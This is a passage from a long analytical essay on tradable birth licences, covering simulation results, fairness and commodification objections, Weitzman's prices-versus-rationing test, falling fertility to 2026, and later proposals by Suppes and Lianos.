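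De la Croix and Gosseries estimated that a child takes about 4 per cent of a parent's time over 25 years (φ = 0.039) and that free education is worth about $43 a year (θ = 43.18). The other estimates are η = 0.578 and γ = 0.107. In the model, parents who earn less than $1,915 a year buy no education. The fitted equations account for 88 per cent of the variation in education spending but only half of the variation in fertility. Because the education data are national totals, the model counts anything a rich country's taxpayers spend on schools above the $43 as a choice by parents.

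Without a cap, the average in the model is 1.38 children per person. De la Croix and Gosseries tested a moderate target of 1.2, which gives a licence price of 21.44, and a strict target of 1, which gives a price of 55.87. Trade redistributes towards poor countries only if the price is above a threshold. The threshold is 44.93 for the strict target and, by the same formula, 45.30 for the moderate one, so only the strict target has this effect.

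Putting their estimates into the formula for n shows the reversal for two illustrative countries, with wages of $3,000 and $30,000 a year.

| Target per person | Licence price | Children per person, wage $3,000 | Children per person, wage $30,000 | Buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.66 | 1.09 | No trade |
| 1.2 | 21.44 | 1.30 | 1.07 | Poorer country |
| 1 | 55.87 | 0.96 | 1.04 | Richer country |

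The richer country hardly changes its behaviour, while the poorer one cuts its births by more than two-fifths under the strict cap and raises its spending on each child's education from about $58 to $134 a year. The same $77 increase adds only 5 per cent to spending per child in the richer country.

With these estimates, the number of children at the threshold price is about 1.05 per person, or 2.1 per woman. Boulding's example of 2.2 births per woman equals 1.1 per person, or slightly less after subtracting infant deaths. A world market with his cap would therefore move almost no money between rich and poor countries.

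These prices look tiny because they are yearly. Over the model's 25-year period, a licence costs about $536 under the moderate cap and $1,397 under the strict one. In their 2009 article, de la Croix and Gosseries drew the same conclusion about trade: expensive licences and exemptions benefit the poor, and cheap licences benefit the rich.

### How large the gains are

Every country's GDP rises under both caps. Poor countries gain proportionally more, even under the moderate cap, when they lose money from trade, because their parents gain so much working time. But in the 2006 paper's charts, the total gain is below 0.3 per cent of GDP for every country, and the part due to trade is between −0.05 and +0.05 per cent.

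These percentages are probably too small by the paper's own reasoning. In the parents' budget, a child takes 3.9 per cent of their time throughout the 25 years. When de la Croix and Gosseries calculate GDP, they divide this 3.9 per cent by 25 again, without explaining why. In a country with a wage of $1,000 a year, births fall from 2.48 to 0.83 per person under the strict cap. If the budget is right, the country's income rises by about 8 per cent, including about 1 per cent from selling licences. Dividing both parts by 25 gives about 0.3 per cent, which matches the top of the chart. The division does not affect who buys and who sells licences, but the effects on income may be much larger than the charts show.

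Even an 8 per cent gain would not show that a cap is worth having, because the figure, like Enke's estimates, leaves out the value of children to their parents. The model also leaves out crowding, pollution and any other harm to others that fewer births would reduce.

The 2006 paper compares incomes rather than welfare, which can be calculated from the utility function that parents maximise. In the country with a wage of $1,000, parents under the strict cap consume more, educate their children better and receive money for spare licences. But they have far fewer children than they wanted, and by their own preferences the overall loss is equivalent to a fall in consumption of about 3 per cent. In the country with a wage of $30,000, the loss is close to zero. The strict cap therefore narrows the income gap but places nearly all the loss of welfare on the poor.

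### Allocating licences by past fertility

Besides giving each country the same number of licences per person, De la Croix and Gosseries tested grandfathering, under which a country receives licences in proportion to the births it would have had without a cap. The term comes from late nineteenth-century laws in southern US states. These laws exempted men, nearly all of them white, from poll taxes and literacy tests for voting if their fathers or grandfathers had already had the vote.

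Grandfathering usually favours the rich in pollution markets because they pollute more, but with births it favours the poor, who have more children. To bring average fertility from 1.38 to 1, grandfathering would give each country licences for about 72 per cent of its uncapped births. The country with a wage of $3,000 would get 1.20 licences per person instead of 1, and the one with $30,000 would get 0.79 and have to buy about 0.25 more.

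In the simulations, grandfathering increased poor countries' GDP gains by about half but changed little else. The licence price rose from 55.87 to 56.30 under the strict cap and from 21.44 to 21.66 under the moderate one, and fertility changed by less than three percentage points in any country. The extra licences work like a fixed gift of money, since a country receives them however many births it has afterwards. An additional birth still requires one licence, so the incentive to avoid it is the same.

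The allocation rule works only if countries cannot raise their allocation by having more children first. De la Croix and Gosseries therefore base allocations on a year before anyone had planned the scheme. They consider the rule plausible for countries but much less so for individuals. Under a pronatalist policy, the rule would have the reverse effect and favour the rich.

The model also leaves out migration, which is important for a market between countries because a country could stay within its cap on births and still grow by admitting people. Gosseries and De la Croix (2007), in *Procreation, Migration and Tradable Quotas*, discuss separate markets for migration, including one in which rich countries would trade quotas for admitting unskilled workers.

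### From countries back to households

De la Croix and Gosseries hoped that a market between countries would appeal to people who object to policing individual parents. Each government could choose gentler measures at home. But the simulation treats each country as a parent who pays for every birth, whereas real parents would face the world price only if their government passed it on. If a poor country's government sold licences abroad, it would still have to keep its citizens' births within the remaining total, and it might keep the money. We can therefore infer little about poor families within countries from a result about income gaps between countries.

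The model also assumes that fines are high enough that nobody breaks the rules. De la Croix and Gosseries add that the fines should not harm the children, who are not responsible for being born without a licence. But a poor family may be able to pay only with money it would have spent on its children. If fines were lowered to protect the children, unlicensed births would reduce the demand for licences. The price could then fall below the threshold, and poor parents who obeyed the rules would be buying licences from the rich.

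Unlike in Boulding's market, all parents in the model have the same taste for children, so none sell licences because they want few children or buy them because they want many. They differ only in their wages and in how well education works for their children. With the same estimates, a parent who could earn $20,000 would have 1.11 children without a cap and one who could earn $100,000 would have 1.06, so trade between them would be negligible. In a real country, much of the trade would probably be between people with similar incomes who want different numbers of children. That trade would have little effect on the income gap, but it is the main advantage of tradable licences over a fixed ration.

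The premise that richer people have fewer children has also weakened since 2006. In *New Economics of Fertility*, Doepke, Hannusch and colleagues report that the pattern still holds in low-income countries, particularly in sub-Saharan Africa, but has largely disappeared within and across high-income ones. American women with more than 16 years of schooling had the lowest fertility in 1980 but no longer did in 2019. Doepke helped build the earlier model that de la Croix and Gosseries adapted. *The Economics of Fertility*, the survey behind the article, adds that the relationship has reversed in some high-income countries. According to N-IUSSP's *Income and fertility*, Swedish women who earn more from work have more children only among those born in the 1970s, while the change came earlier for men.

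If the rich already have as many children as the poor, they could become the buyers even at a low licence price. Boulding's claim would then be more plausible within a rich country today than the simulation suggests. But setting θ to zero would not be enough to test this. Doepke and colleagues attribute the new pattern to how easily women can combine a career with a family, which depends on childcare, fathers' help, social norms and the job market, none of which are in the model.

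Fertility also may not always fall when children become more expensive. In a more recent model, from *How many parents does it take?* (2026), a subsidy for births can raise or lower fertility, depending on how many children the household had settled on before. In one variant, fertility hardly changes even when the subsidy triples. If real parents behaved like this, several licence prices might meet the same target, or only an extreme price might meet it.

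Critics also care about inequalities other than income. Gadoury-Sansfaçon (2026), in *Critique des droits négociables de procréation*, argues that tradable licences would worsen injustice because the rich could buy more while poverty would force the poor to sell. In the model, trade makes incomes more equal under these same conditions. The two views are compatible because the poor can gain money from selling licences and have fewer children as a result.

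Gadoury-Sansfaçon reports that Bognar, who defends the licences, uses the model to argue that trade would reduce inequality in the long run. Gadoury-Sansfaçon replies that a single payment may do little about poverty while its causes remain. The simulation supports this doubt, since under the strict cap a person in the country with a wage of $1,000 would sell about a sixth of a licence and receive about $233 over 25 years, less than three months' full-time earnings.

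## Whether permission to have a child should be for sale

Income figures alone are not enough to judge whether a market in birth licences is fair. People also object to the licences for different reasons, and answering one objection may not answer the others. Some deny that a state may limit births at all. Others would accept a limit but think it unfair for money to determine who has children. Still others think that selling the right to have a child would degrade parenthood even if everyone were equally rich.

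### Whether a state may limit births

The Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 gives adults the right to marry and found a family. In 1968, four years after Boulding's book, a United Nations conference in Tehran proclaimed that parents have a right to decide freely and responsibly how many children to have and when. The word "responsibly" left open whether that right could be limited.

Several interests support a right to have children. A state can't prevent or end a pregnancy against a woman's will without interfering with her body. For many people, raising a child is the most important thing they ever do. Family size can also be a matter of religion, and most people think a government should not take sides on religion.

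These interests protect different things. Control over one's body rules out forced sterilisation and forced abortion, however many children someone has, but it does not obviously rule out a charge for having another. The interest in raising a child is strongest for a first child, and adoption can sometimes satisfy it. Someone with four children loses much less if the state discourages a fifth, unless their faith or way of life calls for a large family.

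In *One Child* (2016), the philosopher Sarah Conly argues that nobody has a right to more than one child when population growth threatens serious harm. She reasons that freedom to act does not normally extend to harming others, including future people. Boulding's allowance of 2.2 children per woman would exceed her limit.

The argument depends on how much harm births do and whether a gentler policy could prevent it. In Cato Unbound's *Population, Fertility, and Liberty*, the economist Bryan Caplan (2011) argues that more people produce more new ideas, which everyone can use, and that pollution taxes and congestion charges deal with environmental damage more cheaply and humanely than limits on births. Cain had made much the same argument about pollution forty years earlier, but he found the point about ideas less convincing.

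Caplan also estimates that an American child will pay about $83,000 more in taxes than it costs the government, valued at birth in 2009 dollars. The 1960s estimate that preventing a birth saved the taxpayer $3,187 left out the child's future taxes, so an additional birth may be a net gain to taxpayers rather than a net cost.

Caplan also mentions India's involuntary sterilisations and China's forced abortions. A licence scheme need not use such methods, but these cases are a reason to distrust any government that promises to limit births gently. Caplan notes that the economist Edwin Dolan discussed Boulding's permits sympathetically in 1971 but ended up endorsing laissez-faire.

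The right to decide family size seems strong enough that a government must try gentler measures before capping births. It probably does not rule out every cap if those measures have failed and the harm is grave. Nobody had shown that the United States met those conditions in 1964.

### Whether trade under a cap harms anyone

The philosopher Michael Sandel considers a state that is going to limit births anyway, first in his 2012 book *What Money Can't Buy* and again in *Market Reasoning as Moral Reasoning*. Sandel (2013) compares a fixed quota of one child per couple, backed by fines, with a voucher for one child that each couple may use or sell. Couples trade only if both sides gain, and a couple who neither buy nor sell can still have one child. Sandel concedes that, by economic reasoning, the voucher is clearly better because it helps some people and harms nobody.

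But tradable licences lead to more births than a fixed ration, even when both schemes set the same limit. In the market of 1,000 women, trade raised births from 1,700 to 2,200, because women who wanted few children sold units that would otherwise have gone unused. If each birth burdens other people, trade adds the burden of 500 more births.

The state could prevent this by issuing licences for only 1,700 births, or 17 units per woman. A woman who wants two children would then have to buy three units. The women together would have to give up 600 births, and only 300 of those, the fourth children, are worth less than $3,000 to their mothers. Ten units would therefore cost more than $3,000, and three more than $900. Under the fixed ration, the woman who wants two children could have had her second for nothing. To protect her, the state would have to issue at least 20 units per woman, allowing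 2,000 births instead of 1,700. In this example, trade must harm either the women who want two children or the people who bear the burden of extra births, unless somebody compensates them.

Being able to sell a licence can also harm someone who doesn't want to sell. A welfare office might count a woman's certificate, worth $2,200 in the example, as savings and refuse to pay benefits until she sold it. A creditor might demand it, or her husband might press her to sell. The law could protect licences from creditors and exclude them from means tests, but it could do little to prevent pressure from a husband.

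Sandel also questions whether sellers consent freely. He argues that a desperately poor peasant who sells a kidney may in effect be coerced by necessity. The same could be true of a woman who sells her last ten units to pay the rent. (Unlike the child she might have had, a mind that someone proposes to copy already exists and could perhaps be asked for its consent.) But forbidding the sale would not help her pay the rent. Her poverty is a reason to give her money, and it is a reason to forbid the sale only if the ban would protect her from pressure or from a choice she would badly regret.

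The state could forbid women to sell their first ten units and let them trade the rest. In the market of 1,000 women, this rule would change nothing, because every woman wanted at least one child and kept the units for it. In a real population, each woman who wanted no children would lose the $1,000 she could have made by selling her first ten units at the same price. Those units would also go unused unless the state issued them to someone else.

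Exploitation is a related worry. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson objects to paid surrogacy because surrogates sympathise with the would-be parents and therefore ask for less money. An essay in Cato Unbound replies that this condemns only exploitative surrogacy, and that professors who care about their students also accept lower pay, yet nobody thinks it wrong to hire them. A licence exchange would be less open to Anderson's objection because a desperate seller would receive the same market price as a rich one, though desperation might still be the reason she sold.

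### When the poorer household wants the child more

Suppose two households want another child and the state is auctioning one licence. The poorer household has $10,000 a year and would give up a fifth of that, or $2,000, to have the child. The richer one has $100,000 a year and would give up a twentieth, or $5,000. If losing the same percentage of income hurts them about equally, the poorer household wants the child much more. The richer one still wins the auction, for a little over $2,000. If both had $55,000 a year and would give up the same shares of it as before, the first household would bid up to $11,000 and the second only $2,750.

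How much people will pay for something depends on how much they want it and how much they would miss the money. Differences in bids mostly reflect how much people want it when incomes are equal, but if incomes are very unequal, a high bid may only mean that the bidder is rich.

If the poorer household already owns the licence, it should accept any offer above $2,500. For this household, a rise from $8,000 to $10,000 makes up for not having the child, and a rise from $10,000 to $12,500 is the same percentage. The richer household can offer $4,000, which would leave the poorer one with $14,000 and no child. The poorer household prefers that to $10,000 and a child. The richer household has the child in both cases, but here the poorer one receives $4,000.

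A ban on sales would let the poorer household have the child it wanted so much, but by its own judgement the household would be worse off than if it could sell its licence. Anyone who supports the ban because it is fairer therefore needs a reason to care who has the children that doesn't depend on what the two households would choose.

The economist James Tobin gave a possible reason in *On Limiting the Domain of Inequality* (1970). He thought a society might reasonably distribute certain necessities more equally than income, a view he called specific egalitarianism. In this and other essays, he proposed combining cash payments to the poor, which leave market prices alone, with an equal distribution of essentials outside the market (Dimand 2003). Tobin discussed births only briefly and did not mention Boulding.

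He did stress that the choice between prices and quotas can depend on how readily supply responds to price. When the price of bread rises, bakers bake more, so a poor family with enough cash can buy bread without taking it from anyone else. Under a cap on births, a higher price doesn't create more licences. Giving poor families cash would help them bid, but each extra child they had would mean one fewer for somebody else. The case for rationing is therefore stronger for births than for bread.

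Many societies already keep some rights out of the market. The economist Arthur Okun, in a chapter that Brookings (2016) put online, notes that Americans receive equal justice, equal political rights and fire protection as members of the same society. Yet that society lets its economic winners feed their pets better than the losers can feed their children. Citizens may not sell their votes, even though some would like to and could find buyers.

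However, an equal ration serves people worse the more their wishes differ. Everyone can use one vote, but a ration of two children is useless to a nun and too small for a couple who want five.

### Weitzman's comparison of prices and rationing

The economist Martin Weitzman worked out when this disadvantage of rationing outweighs the market's bias towards the rich. Weitzman (1977), in *Is the Price System or Rationing More Effective in Getting a Commodity*, supposes that a person facing a price p buys

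x = A − Bλp + ε.

A and B are constants. The number ε measures how much more or less the person needs the good than other people do, and averages zero. The number λ measures how much an extra dollar matters to the person. It averages one and is higher for the poor, so they respond more strongly to the price.

Weitzman's ideal is the distribution that a market would produce if everyone had the same income. Each person would receive x̄ + ε, the average amount available adjusted for need. An equal ration gives everyone x̄ and misses the ideal by ε. In a market with unequal incomes, the price settles where A − Bp equals x̄. Each person then buys x̄ + ε + Bp(1 − λ), which misses the ideal by Bp(1 − λ). Weitzman squares these errors and averages them. The market serves need better than the ration does when

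V(ε) > B²p²V(λ),

where V is the variance, the average squared distance from the mean.

For example, if four groups of equal size together average two children, two of the groups might average 2.5 children and the other two 1.5 when incomes are equal. The third column of the table shows the market's results when income changes demand by a quarter of a child, and the fourth shows them when it changes demand by a whole child.

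| Group | Children with equal incomes | Market, small effect of income | Market, large effect of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richer, wants more | 2.5 | 2.75 | 3.5 |
| Poorer, wants more | 2.5 | 2.25 | 1.5 |
| Richer, wants fewer | 1.5 | 1.75 | 2.5 |
| Poorer, wants fewer | 1.5 | 1.25 | 0.5 |

The equal ration leaves everyone half a child away from the ideal, which gives an average squared error of 0.25. The market's error is 0.06 when income has a small effect, but 1 when it has a large one. In the last column, richer people who want few children have more children than poorer people who want many.

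Another version of the test uses only what people buy. If need and income are unrelated, the market does better when more than half of the variance in purchases is between people with the same income. Fertility in rich countries now differs little by income, which would seem to favour trade, but nobody there pays for a licence, and the effect of income grows with the price.

That last point is a problem for Boulding's scheme. In de la Croix and Gosseries's model, licences move money from rich to poor only if they are expensive. But in Weitzman's model, the more expensive licences are, the more income determines who has children.

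Weitzman's test measures only who ends up with the good, though he admits that where the money goes "might just be the most relevant consideration of all". In Boulding's scheme, much of the money goes to people who sell licences, and the test leaves out the $4,000 that the poorer household receives. Weitzman accepts that everyone gains when people can resell ration tickets, even though the tickets may not reach those who need them most. Whether that gain matters more than who gets the licences depends on whether children belong with the goods that Tobin wanted to distribute equally. Weitzman's examples of such goods include food, shelter, legal aid and medical care, and he concedes that drawing the line is always somewhat arbitrary.

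There are also designs between a free market and a fixed ration. Dworczak, Kominers and Akbarpour (2021), in *Redistribution through Markets*, study a planner who knows that money matters more to some people than to others but cannot tell which people. They find that if sellers are poorer than buyers, it can be best to tax trades and share the proceeds among the sellers. If people on the same side of the market are very unequal, controlled prices can be best, even though some people who want to trade then cannot. The tax is easier to apply to birth licences, provided the sellers are in fact poorer than the buyers.

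### Daly's reply on fairness

According to de la Croix and Gosseries, Daly answered the charge of unfairness by saying that any injustice comes from the existing distribution of wealth, not from the licences. He is right in the example of the two households. If the poorer household had more than $20,000 a year, it would want more than $5,000 for its licence, so it would keep the licence and have the child. Rich families also outbid poor ones for houses, but few people conclude that houses should not be sold.

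Unlike a house, a birth licence is scarce only because the government has set a cap. Before the cap, a poorer household could have had another child without bidding against anyone. A state that introduces the cap knows how unequal incomes are, and it is responsible for the combined effect of the cap and that inequality. It cannot excuse the result by arguing that the market would be fair under a better distribution of wealth if it has no plan to bring that distribution about. Weitzman similarly argues that, in markets generally, the payments that would make everyone better off "practically never" reach the losers.

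Daly had such a plan, since his steady-state economy would also limit income and wealth. His reply is therefore a stronger defence of his whole programme than of the licences alone.

He also argued that the licences would reduce inequality because everyone would receive an equal share of a new asset. De la Croix and Gosseries object that equal shares alone do not explain the reduction. An equal gift does matter more to the poor, since $2,200 is 22 per cent of an income of $10,000 but only 2.2 per cent of $100,000. But nobody needed a licence before the cap, so the certificate is only partly a gift. A woman who wants two children must use 20 of her 22 units to keep a freedom she already had, so she gains only the $200 that the other two units are worth.

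Daly added that, from the children's point of view, there is "something to be said" for making them more likely to be born richer. That is true, but it does not address the poor parents' complaint. The same argument would equally support giving every licence to the rich, which Daly did not propose.

### Whether a sale degrades parenthood

Sandel's main objection would remain even if everyone had the same income. He argues that people corrupt a good when they value it in a lower way than it deserves. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Mind the Economy/Justice 105* quotes his extreme example, in which people have children to sell for profit and so treat them as things to use.

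Sandel illustrates the difference between unfairness and corruption with companies that hire people, some of them homeless, to queue for lobbyists who want seats at hearings of the US Congress. The state could make access fairer by taxing the lobbyists and giving ordinary citizens vouchers for the same service. He would still object, because access to Congress would remain for sale.

He argues that in a market for birth licences, a couple who want another child must persuade others to sell their right to have one. He asks whether parents' love for their children would be tainted if they had obtained some of those children by "bribing other couples to remain childless", and whether they would be tempted to hide this from the children. He concludes that trade would corrupt parenthood in ways that a fixed quota, however odious, would not.

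The objection is strongest against a scheme that gives each couple one licence, because a couple who sell theirs give up the chance of any child. On Boulding's figures, each woman receives certificates for 2.2 children, and a seller usually has children too. In the market of 1,000 women, every seller had one or two children and sold the units she had left over. A parent might find buying leftover units easier to explain to a child. Parents also pay large sums for fertility treatment and adoption, and as far as anyone can tell, they don't love their children less.

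Sandel's evidence that prices can change norms comes from a study of Israeli childcare centres by the economists Gneezy and Rustichini. When the centres began to fine parents who collected their children late, more parents came late. Sandel thinks parents had previously felt guilty about imposing on the teachers but now regarded lateness as a service they could buy. The study supports his claim that a price can displace a sense of obligation. But it measured punctuality, so it is only weak evidence that selling licences would make parents love their children less. And although the fines led to more lateness, a change in norms would not lead to more births under an enforced cap.

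A fixed quota can also turn into a market. Sandel reports that the fine for breaking China's one-child policy reached 200,000 yuan (about $31,000) in major cities, and that rich people increasingly treated it as the price of another child. Officials did not want to sell the right to extra children, so they raised fines for the rich, denounced celebrities who broke the rule and banned them from television. But the state was in effect already selling that right, and poorer couples who kept to the limit received nothing. A Cato Institute review of Sandel's book criticizes him for comparing actual markets with an ideal state, and on this point the criticism seems fair.

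Another of Sandel's arguments does not depend on what people come to feel. Canada banned walrus hunting in 1928 but exempted Inuit who lived by it, and later allowed them to sell part of their quota to trophy hunters. The number of walruses killed stayed the same. Sandel objects that the exemption existed to respect a way of life and that selling it turned it into a source of cash. By analogy, if the state gives people birth licences because having children matters so much, someone who sells one defeats the purpose of giving it. Boulding could reply that his certificates were meant to divide a fixed total of births with as little control over people as possible, and that selling a licence serves this purpose as well as using it does.

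The philosophers Jason Brennan and Peter Jaworski reject this whole class of objection in *If you may do it for free, you may for money*. They argue that payment never makes a permissible act wrong, though it may make a wrong act worse. In their view, selling tickets to a dog fight is wrong only because holding one is wrong, and hiring a killer is wrong because murder is wrong.

One apparent counterexample to the principle is that a judge may rule for a defendant, but not in return for money. A defender of the principle can reply that the judge has a duty to decide on the merits and breaks it by selling the verdict. The question is then whether holders of birth licences have a comparable duty not to let money decide whether they have a child. Sandel's argument needs something like this duty, but he does not show that they have it.

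The principle also creates a difficulty for critics who would forbid sales but allow gifts. Boulding let women acquire units by gift, and it is hard to see anything degrading in a woman who wants no children giving hers to a sister who wants three. If that is permissible, Brennan and Jaworski would let her sell them as well. Their principle is consistent with a ban on selling votes, because citizens may not give their votes away either. Critics could likewise forbid every transfer of birth licences, but then the sister could not have her third child.

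## The proposal in a period of falling birth rates, 2010-2026

The disputes about fairness concern licences that cost money. A licence under Boulding's scheme would now cost nothing in most countries, because women there have fewer children than his cap would allow.

### World fertility in 2026

Women worldwide had about five children each in the 1960s, 3.3 in 1990 and 2.2 in 2024, according to the United Nations' *World Fertility 2024* (2025). Fertility is below 2.1 births per woman in 131 of 237 countries and areas, including India, the United States and Brazil. Together, these 131 have 68 per cent of the world's people. China, South Korea, Singapore and Ukraine have fewer than one birth per woman. Thirteen per cent of countries, most of them in sub-Saharan Africa, still have four or more.

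These estimates come from the 2024 edition of the UN's population projections, which the UN Population Division still listed as its flagship report in October 2026. The UN Population Fund's (UNFPA) 2026 report also gives a world figure of 2.2, according to *UN agency* (2026), an article on the Philippine news site Philstar.

The UN expects the world average to fall to 2.1 births per woman in 2050 and 1.8 in 2100. The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick think that fertility may already have fallen below replacement. According to Qazinform's *Global fertility may have fallen below replacement level for the first time*, they estimate at most 2.19 births per woman in 2026, while the UN projected 2.23. They also put global replacement at about 2.20 instead of 2.1, because death rates and the ratio of boys to girls vary between countries. They admit that the 0.01 gap between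 their two figures is within measurement error. But if they are even roughly right, women worldwide now have almost exactly the number of children that Boulding's certificates would have allowed.

### When a licence costs nothing

Suppose that in a new market of 1,000 women, 200 would have no children, 300 would have one, 400 two and 100 three. They would have 1,400 children and need 14,000 units, but under Boulding's figures they would receive 22,000. The women who wanted a third child would need 800 more units, and the others would have 8,800 to spare. The price would therefore be zero, and the state would pay to issue certificates and check births without preventing any births.

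A fixed ration of two children per woman would still prevent the 100 third births, even though total births were already far below the cap. Tradable licences at least stop restricting people when births are below the cap and the restriction serves no purpose.

The price of a licence depends on how many children people would actually have, given their rents, jobs and partners, not on how many they want. UN News' *Why lower fertility does not have to mean economic decline* (2026) reports that most people worldwide say they want two or more children, but many have one or none. If better housing and childcare led every woman in the example with fewer than three children to have one more, births would rise by 900, to 2,300. The licences would then have a price again, and the cap would prevent some of the births the new policies had made possible.

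### Why no state has tried exemptions

De la Croix and Gosseries designed exemptions for countries with too few births. Women with fewer children than the target must buy them from women with more. If the target in the example is two children per woman, the 200 childless women owe 400 exemptions and the 300 women with one child owe 300. The mothers of three have only 100 to sell, so the price must rise until the women have 600 more children in total.

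The price of an exemption might have to rise very far. Global Issues' *Will Low Fertility Rates Return to the Replacement Level Any Time Soon?* (2025) notes that incentives for births may raise low fertility slightly, but that fertility tends to stay low once it has fallen below replacement. Suppose each $10,000 added to the price led to 50 more births among the 1,000 women. The price would have to be $120,000 to reach the target, and a woman who remained childless would owe $240,000. De la Croix and Gosseries require that poor households be able to afford to have no children. Where births respond weakly to money, there may be no price that meets both this requirement and the target.

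No state has tried exemptions, probably in part because the bill would be so large. Women would also receive it at about the age of menopause, when they can no longer avoid it by having a child. Many of them would have wanted children, since the United Nations finds that more people in low-fertility countries remain childless than intended to.

Many governments have encouraged births in other ways. Abegão cites a 2017 UN figure that 62 per cent of countries with fertility below replacement had policies to raise it. A government can pay parents the same amount for each child through family benefits funded by general taxation, so nobody receives a bill for being childless. It also knows roughly what the benefits will cost, whereas under exemptions it would have to accept whatever price met the target. That would be risky in countries with very low fertility, where the UN considers a return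 to 2.1 within thirty years very unlikely.

UNFPA's 2026 report does not recommend pursuing such a target. According to *UN agency*, it advises governments to adapt their policies on employment, migration, care and ageing instead of focusing narrowly on raising or lowering fertility.

### How pollution control can raise births

Cain and Caplan both argued that a government worried about pollution should deal with pollution directly and leave births alone. In *The natalist bias of pollution control* (2011; published in the *Journal of Environmental Economics and Management* in 2012), De la Croix and Gosseries argue that a tax on pollution or a market in pollution quotas encourages people to have more children, so a government cannot easily separate the two.

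A parent who could earn $20,000 a year and would spend 5 per cent of her time on a child would lose $1,000 a year in earnings. If a pollution tax makes production more expensive, her employer can't afford to pay as much for the same work, and her full-time wage might fall to $16,000. The child would then cost her only $800 a year. Leisure would also cost her less in lost earnings, because the tax falls on production and not on time spent at home.

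In de la Croix and Gosseries's 2006 formula, a lower wage raises fertility among parents who pay for schooling, even though it also makes them poorer, which might lead them to have fewer children. With the paper's estimates and a constant price of schooling, a 20% fall in wages would raise births per person from 1.66 to 1.94 in the country with a wage of $3,000, but only from 1.09 to 1.10 in the country with a wage of $30,000. The effect would be stronger if the government returned the tax revenue in equal payments, because parents would recover some of the lost income while children stayed cheaper.

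Population growth then makes pollution harder to control. Suppose 100 people share a cap of 1,000 tonnes, or 10 tonnes each, and each generation is a tenth larger than the last. After two generations there are 121 people, and each can emit only 8.3 tonnes. If the government uses a tax instead and everyone still emits 10 tonnes, the total rises to 1,210 tonnes, and the government must raise the tax to bring it back to 1,000. Under either policy, each person has to pollute less. De la Croix and Gosseries take technology as given, so polluting less means producing less. Wages fall again, parents give up even less income when they spend time raising children, and over the generations the population grows while production per person declines.

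Parents, like Hardin's herders, bear only a small share of this loss. When a 101st person receives an equal share of the 1,000 tonnes, each of the other 100 loses about a tenth of a tonne. Giving each copy of a digital mind an equal share would have the same effect.

De la Croix and Gosseries suggest capping population too, as "one possible solution". For the parent in the example, a $200-a-year licence would bring the cost of a child back to $1,000. A government that already subsidised births could get much the same result by reducing the subsidy.

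The argument depends on the other effects of cleaner air. Cafferata and Dávila-Fernández (2024), in *How robust is the natalist bias of pollution control?*, use a similar model but allow a better environment to make people more productive and let society spend money on cleaning up. They find that a pollution tax then does not necessarily shift people away from production permanently. A healthier worker may earn enough to make up for the tax, so parents again give up more income when they spend time on a child.

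Pollution may also change how much people enjoy what they buy. *Pollution effects on consumption demand and fertility* (Bosi, Buso and Desmarchelier, 2026) models people who divide their youth between work and children, then live on their savings in old age, amid pollution. If pollution makes spending later in life less enjoyable, for instance, young people may have less reason to work and save for retirement. Controlling pollution could then lead them to work more and have fewer children.

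Falling fertility also weakens the argument for a second cap. De la Croix and Gosseries's mechanism makes births higher than they would otherwise be, but births can still fall. If each generation is a tenth smaller than the last, the 100 people become 81 after two generations, and each can emit 12.3 tonnes under the same cap. Pollution control might slow this improvement without reversing it. A cap on births at replacement level would not prevent the slowdown, because births would already be below the cap.

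### Suppes's birthrights

In a country with low fertility, a cap would affect births only if it were well below replacement. Unlike Boulding's proposal, two later ones aim for a much smaller population.

In *Less People*, an essay from about 2010, the philosopher Patrick Suppes imagined the world's population falling to about a quarter of its 2008 level by 2200, or roughly 1.7 billion people on his figures. He thought it too early to ask what size would be best.

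Everyone would receive one birthright at birth, so a couple could have two children without buying anything. A person could use the birthright alone or with a partner, or sell it, but could not undo the sale. Couples who wanted more than two children would buy extra rights, and Suppes thought the state might first assess their fitness as parents, as it does with adoption. Where crowding was severe, the state could buy up birthrights. Each large country would run its own market, and smaller countries would be encouraged to form joint ones.

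A couple expecting triplets would have to buy a third birthright to carry all three to term. Suppes defended abortion as ultimately the pregnant woman's decision, but he did not say what would happen if she refused an abortion and could not afford the third birthright. This makes it hard to accept his claim that "no one is being coerced" under his market.

His allocation would also miss his target by a wide margin unless many rights went unused. Two children per couple is slightly below replacement, so each generation would be about 5 per cent smaller than the last. After about six generations, from 2008 to 2200, the population would still be nearly three-quarters of its original size. Reaching his target of a quarter would require an average of about 1.7 children per woman, or fewer given the delay before lower birth rates reduce the population. The state would have to buy roughly one birthright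 in six, or people would have to leave that many unused. The UN projects a rate close to this, 1.8 births per woman in 2100, without a market.

Suppes expected critics to worry about a shortage of young workers. He replied that a shortage would raise the wages of the lowest paid, and that robots and software would take over much service work. He saw longer lives as a further reason for fewer births, since more people would be alive at once.

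### Lianos's reproduction rights

The economist Theodore Lianos devised his "market for human reproduction rights" independently of Boulding and Daly, according to Abegão, who describes the 2018 version. Lianos had earlier calculated that the world could support at most 2.5 billion people at an income of $11,000 a year each. He proposed giving every couple three shares, each worth half a child, and letting couples trade them worldwide. A couple who wanted two children would buy one more share, and a couple who wanted none could sell all three.

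| | Boulding | Suppes | Lianos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Each generation replaces itself | About 1.7 billion people by 2200 | 2.5 billion people or fewer |
| Allocation | 22 tenths of a child to each girl | One birthright to each person | Three half-child shares to each couple |
| Births allowed per woman | 2.2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Trading | Sale, gift or inheritance | National markets at first; sales irrevocable | World market |

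If every couple wanted two children, some would probably still trade, though Abegão writes that nobody would and that the scheme would become a one-child policy. After having one child, each couple would hold a spare share that was useless by itself. The couples who cared least about a second child would sell theirs to the couples who cared most. Half would end up with two children and half with one, so the average would still be 1.5.

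At 1.5 children per woman, each generation would be almost 30 per cent smaller than the last. After three or four generations, births would be low enough for a population of 2.5 billion, and the population would fall to that size later. The state would then have to issue more shares to stop the population from shrinking further.

Abegão also asks what happens if people use or sell their shares and then form a new couple. If the state gave every new couple three more shares, people could raise their allocation by changing partners. Lianos considered giving the shares to individuals instead, which would prevent this and let single people have children. The state could set the value of a share at 0.4 or 0.6 of a child, depending on how fast it wanted the population to fall.

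Lianos expected the world market to move money from relatively rich people to relatively poor ones. Current birth rates make this doubtful for trade between countries. South Korea and Singapore have fewer than one birth per woman, so couples there could sell more than a third of their shares without changing their plans. Nigeria, with at least four births per woman, would be a buyer unless its fertility fell by more than three-fifths.

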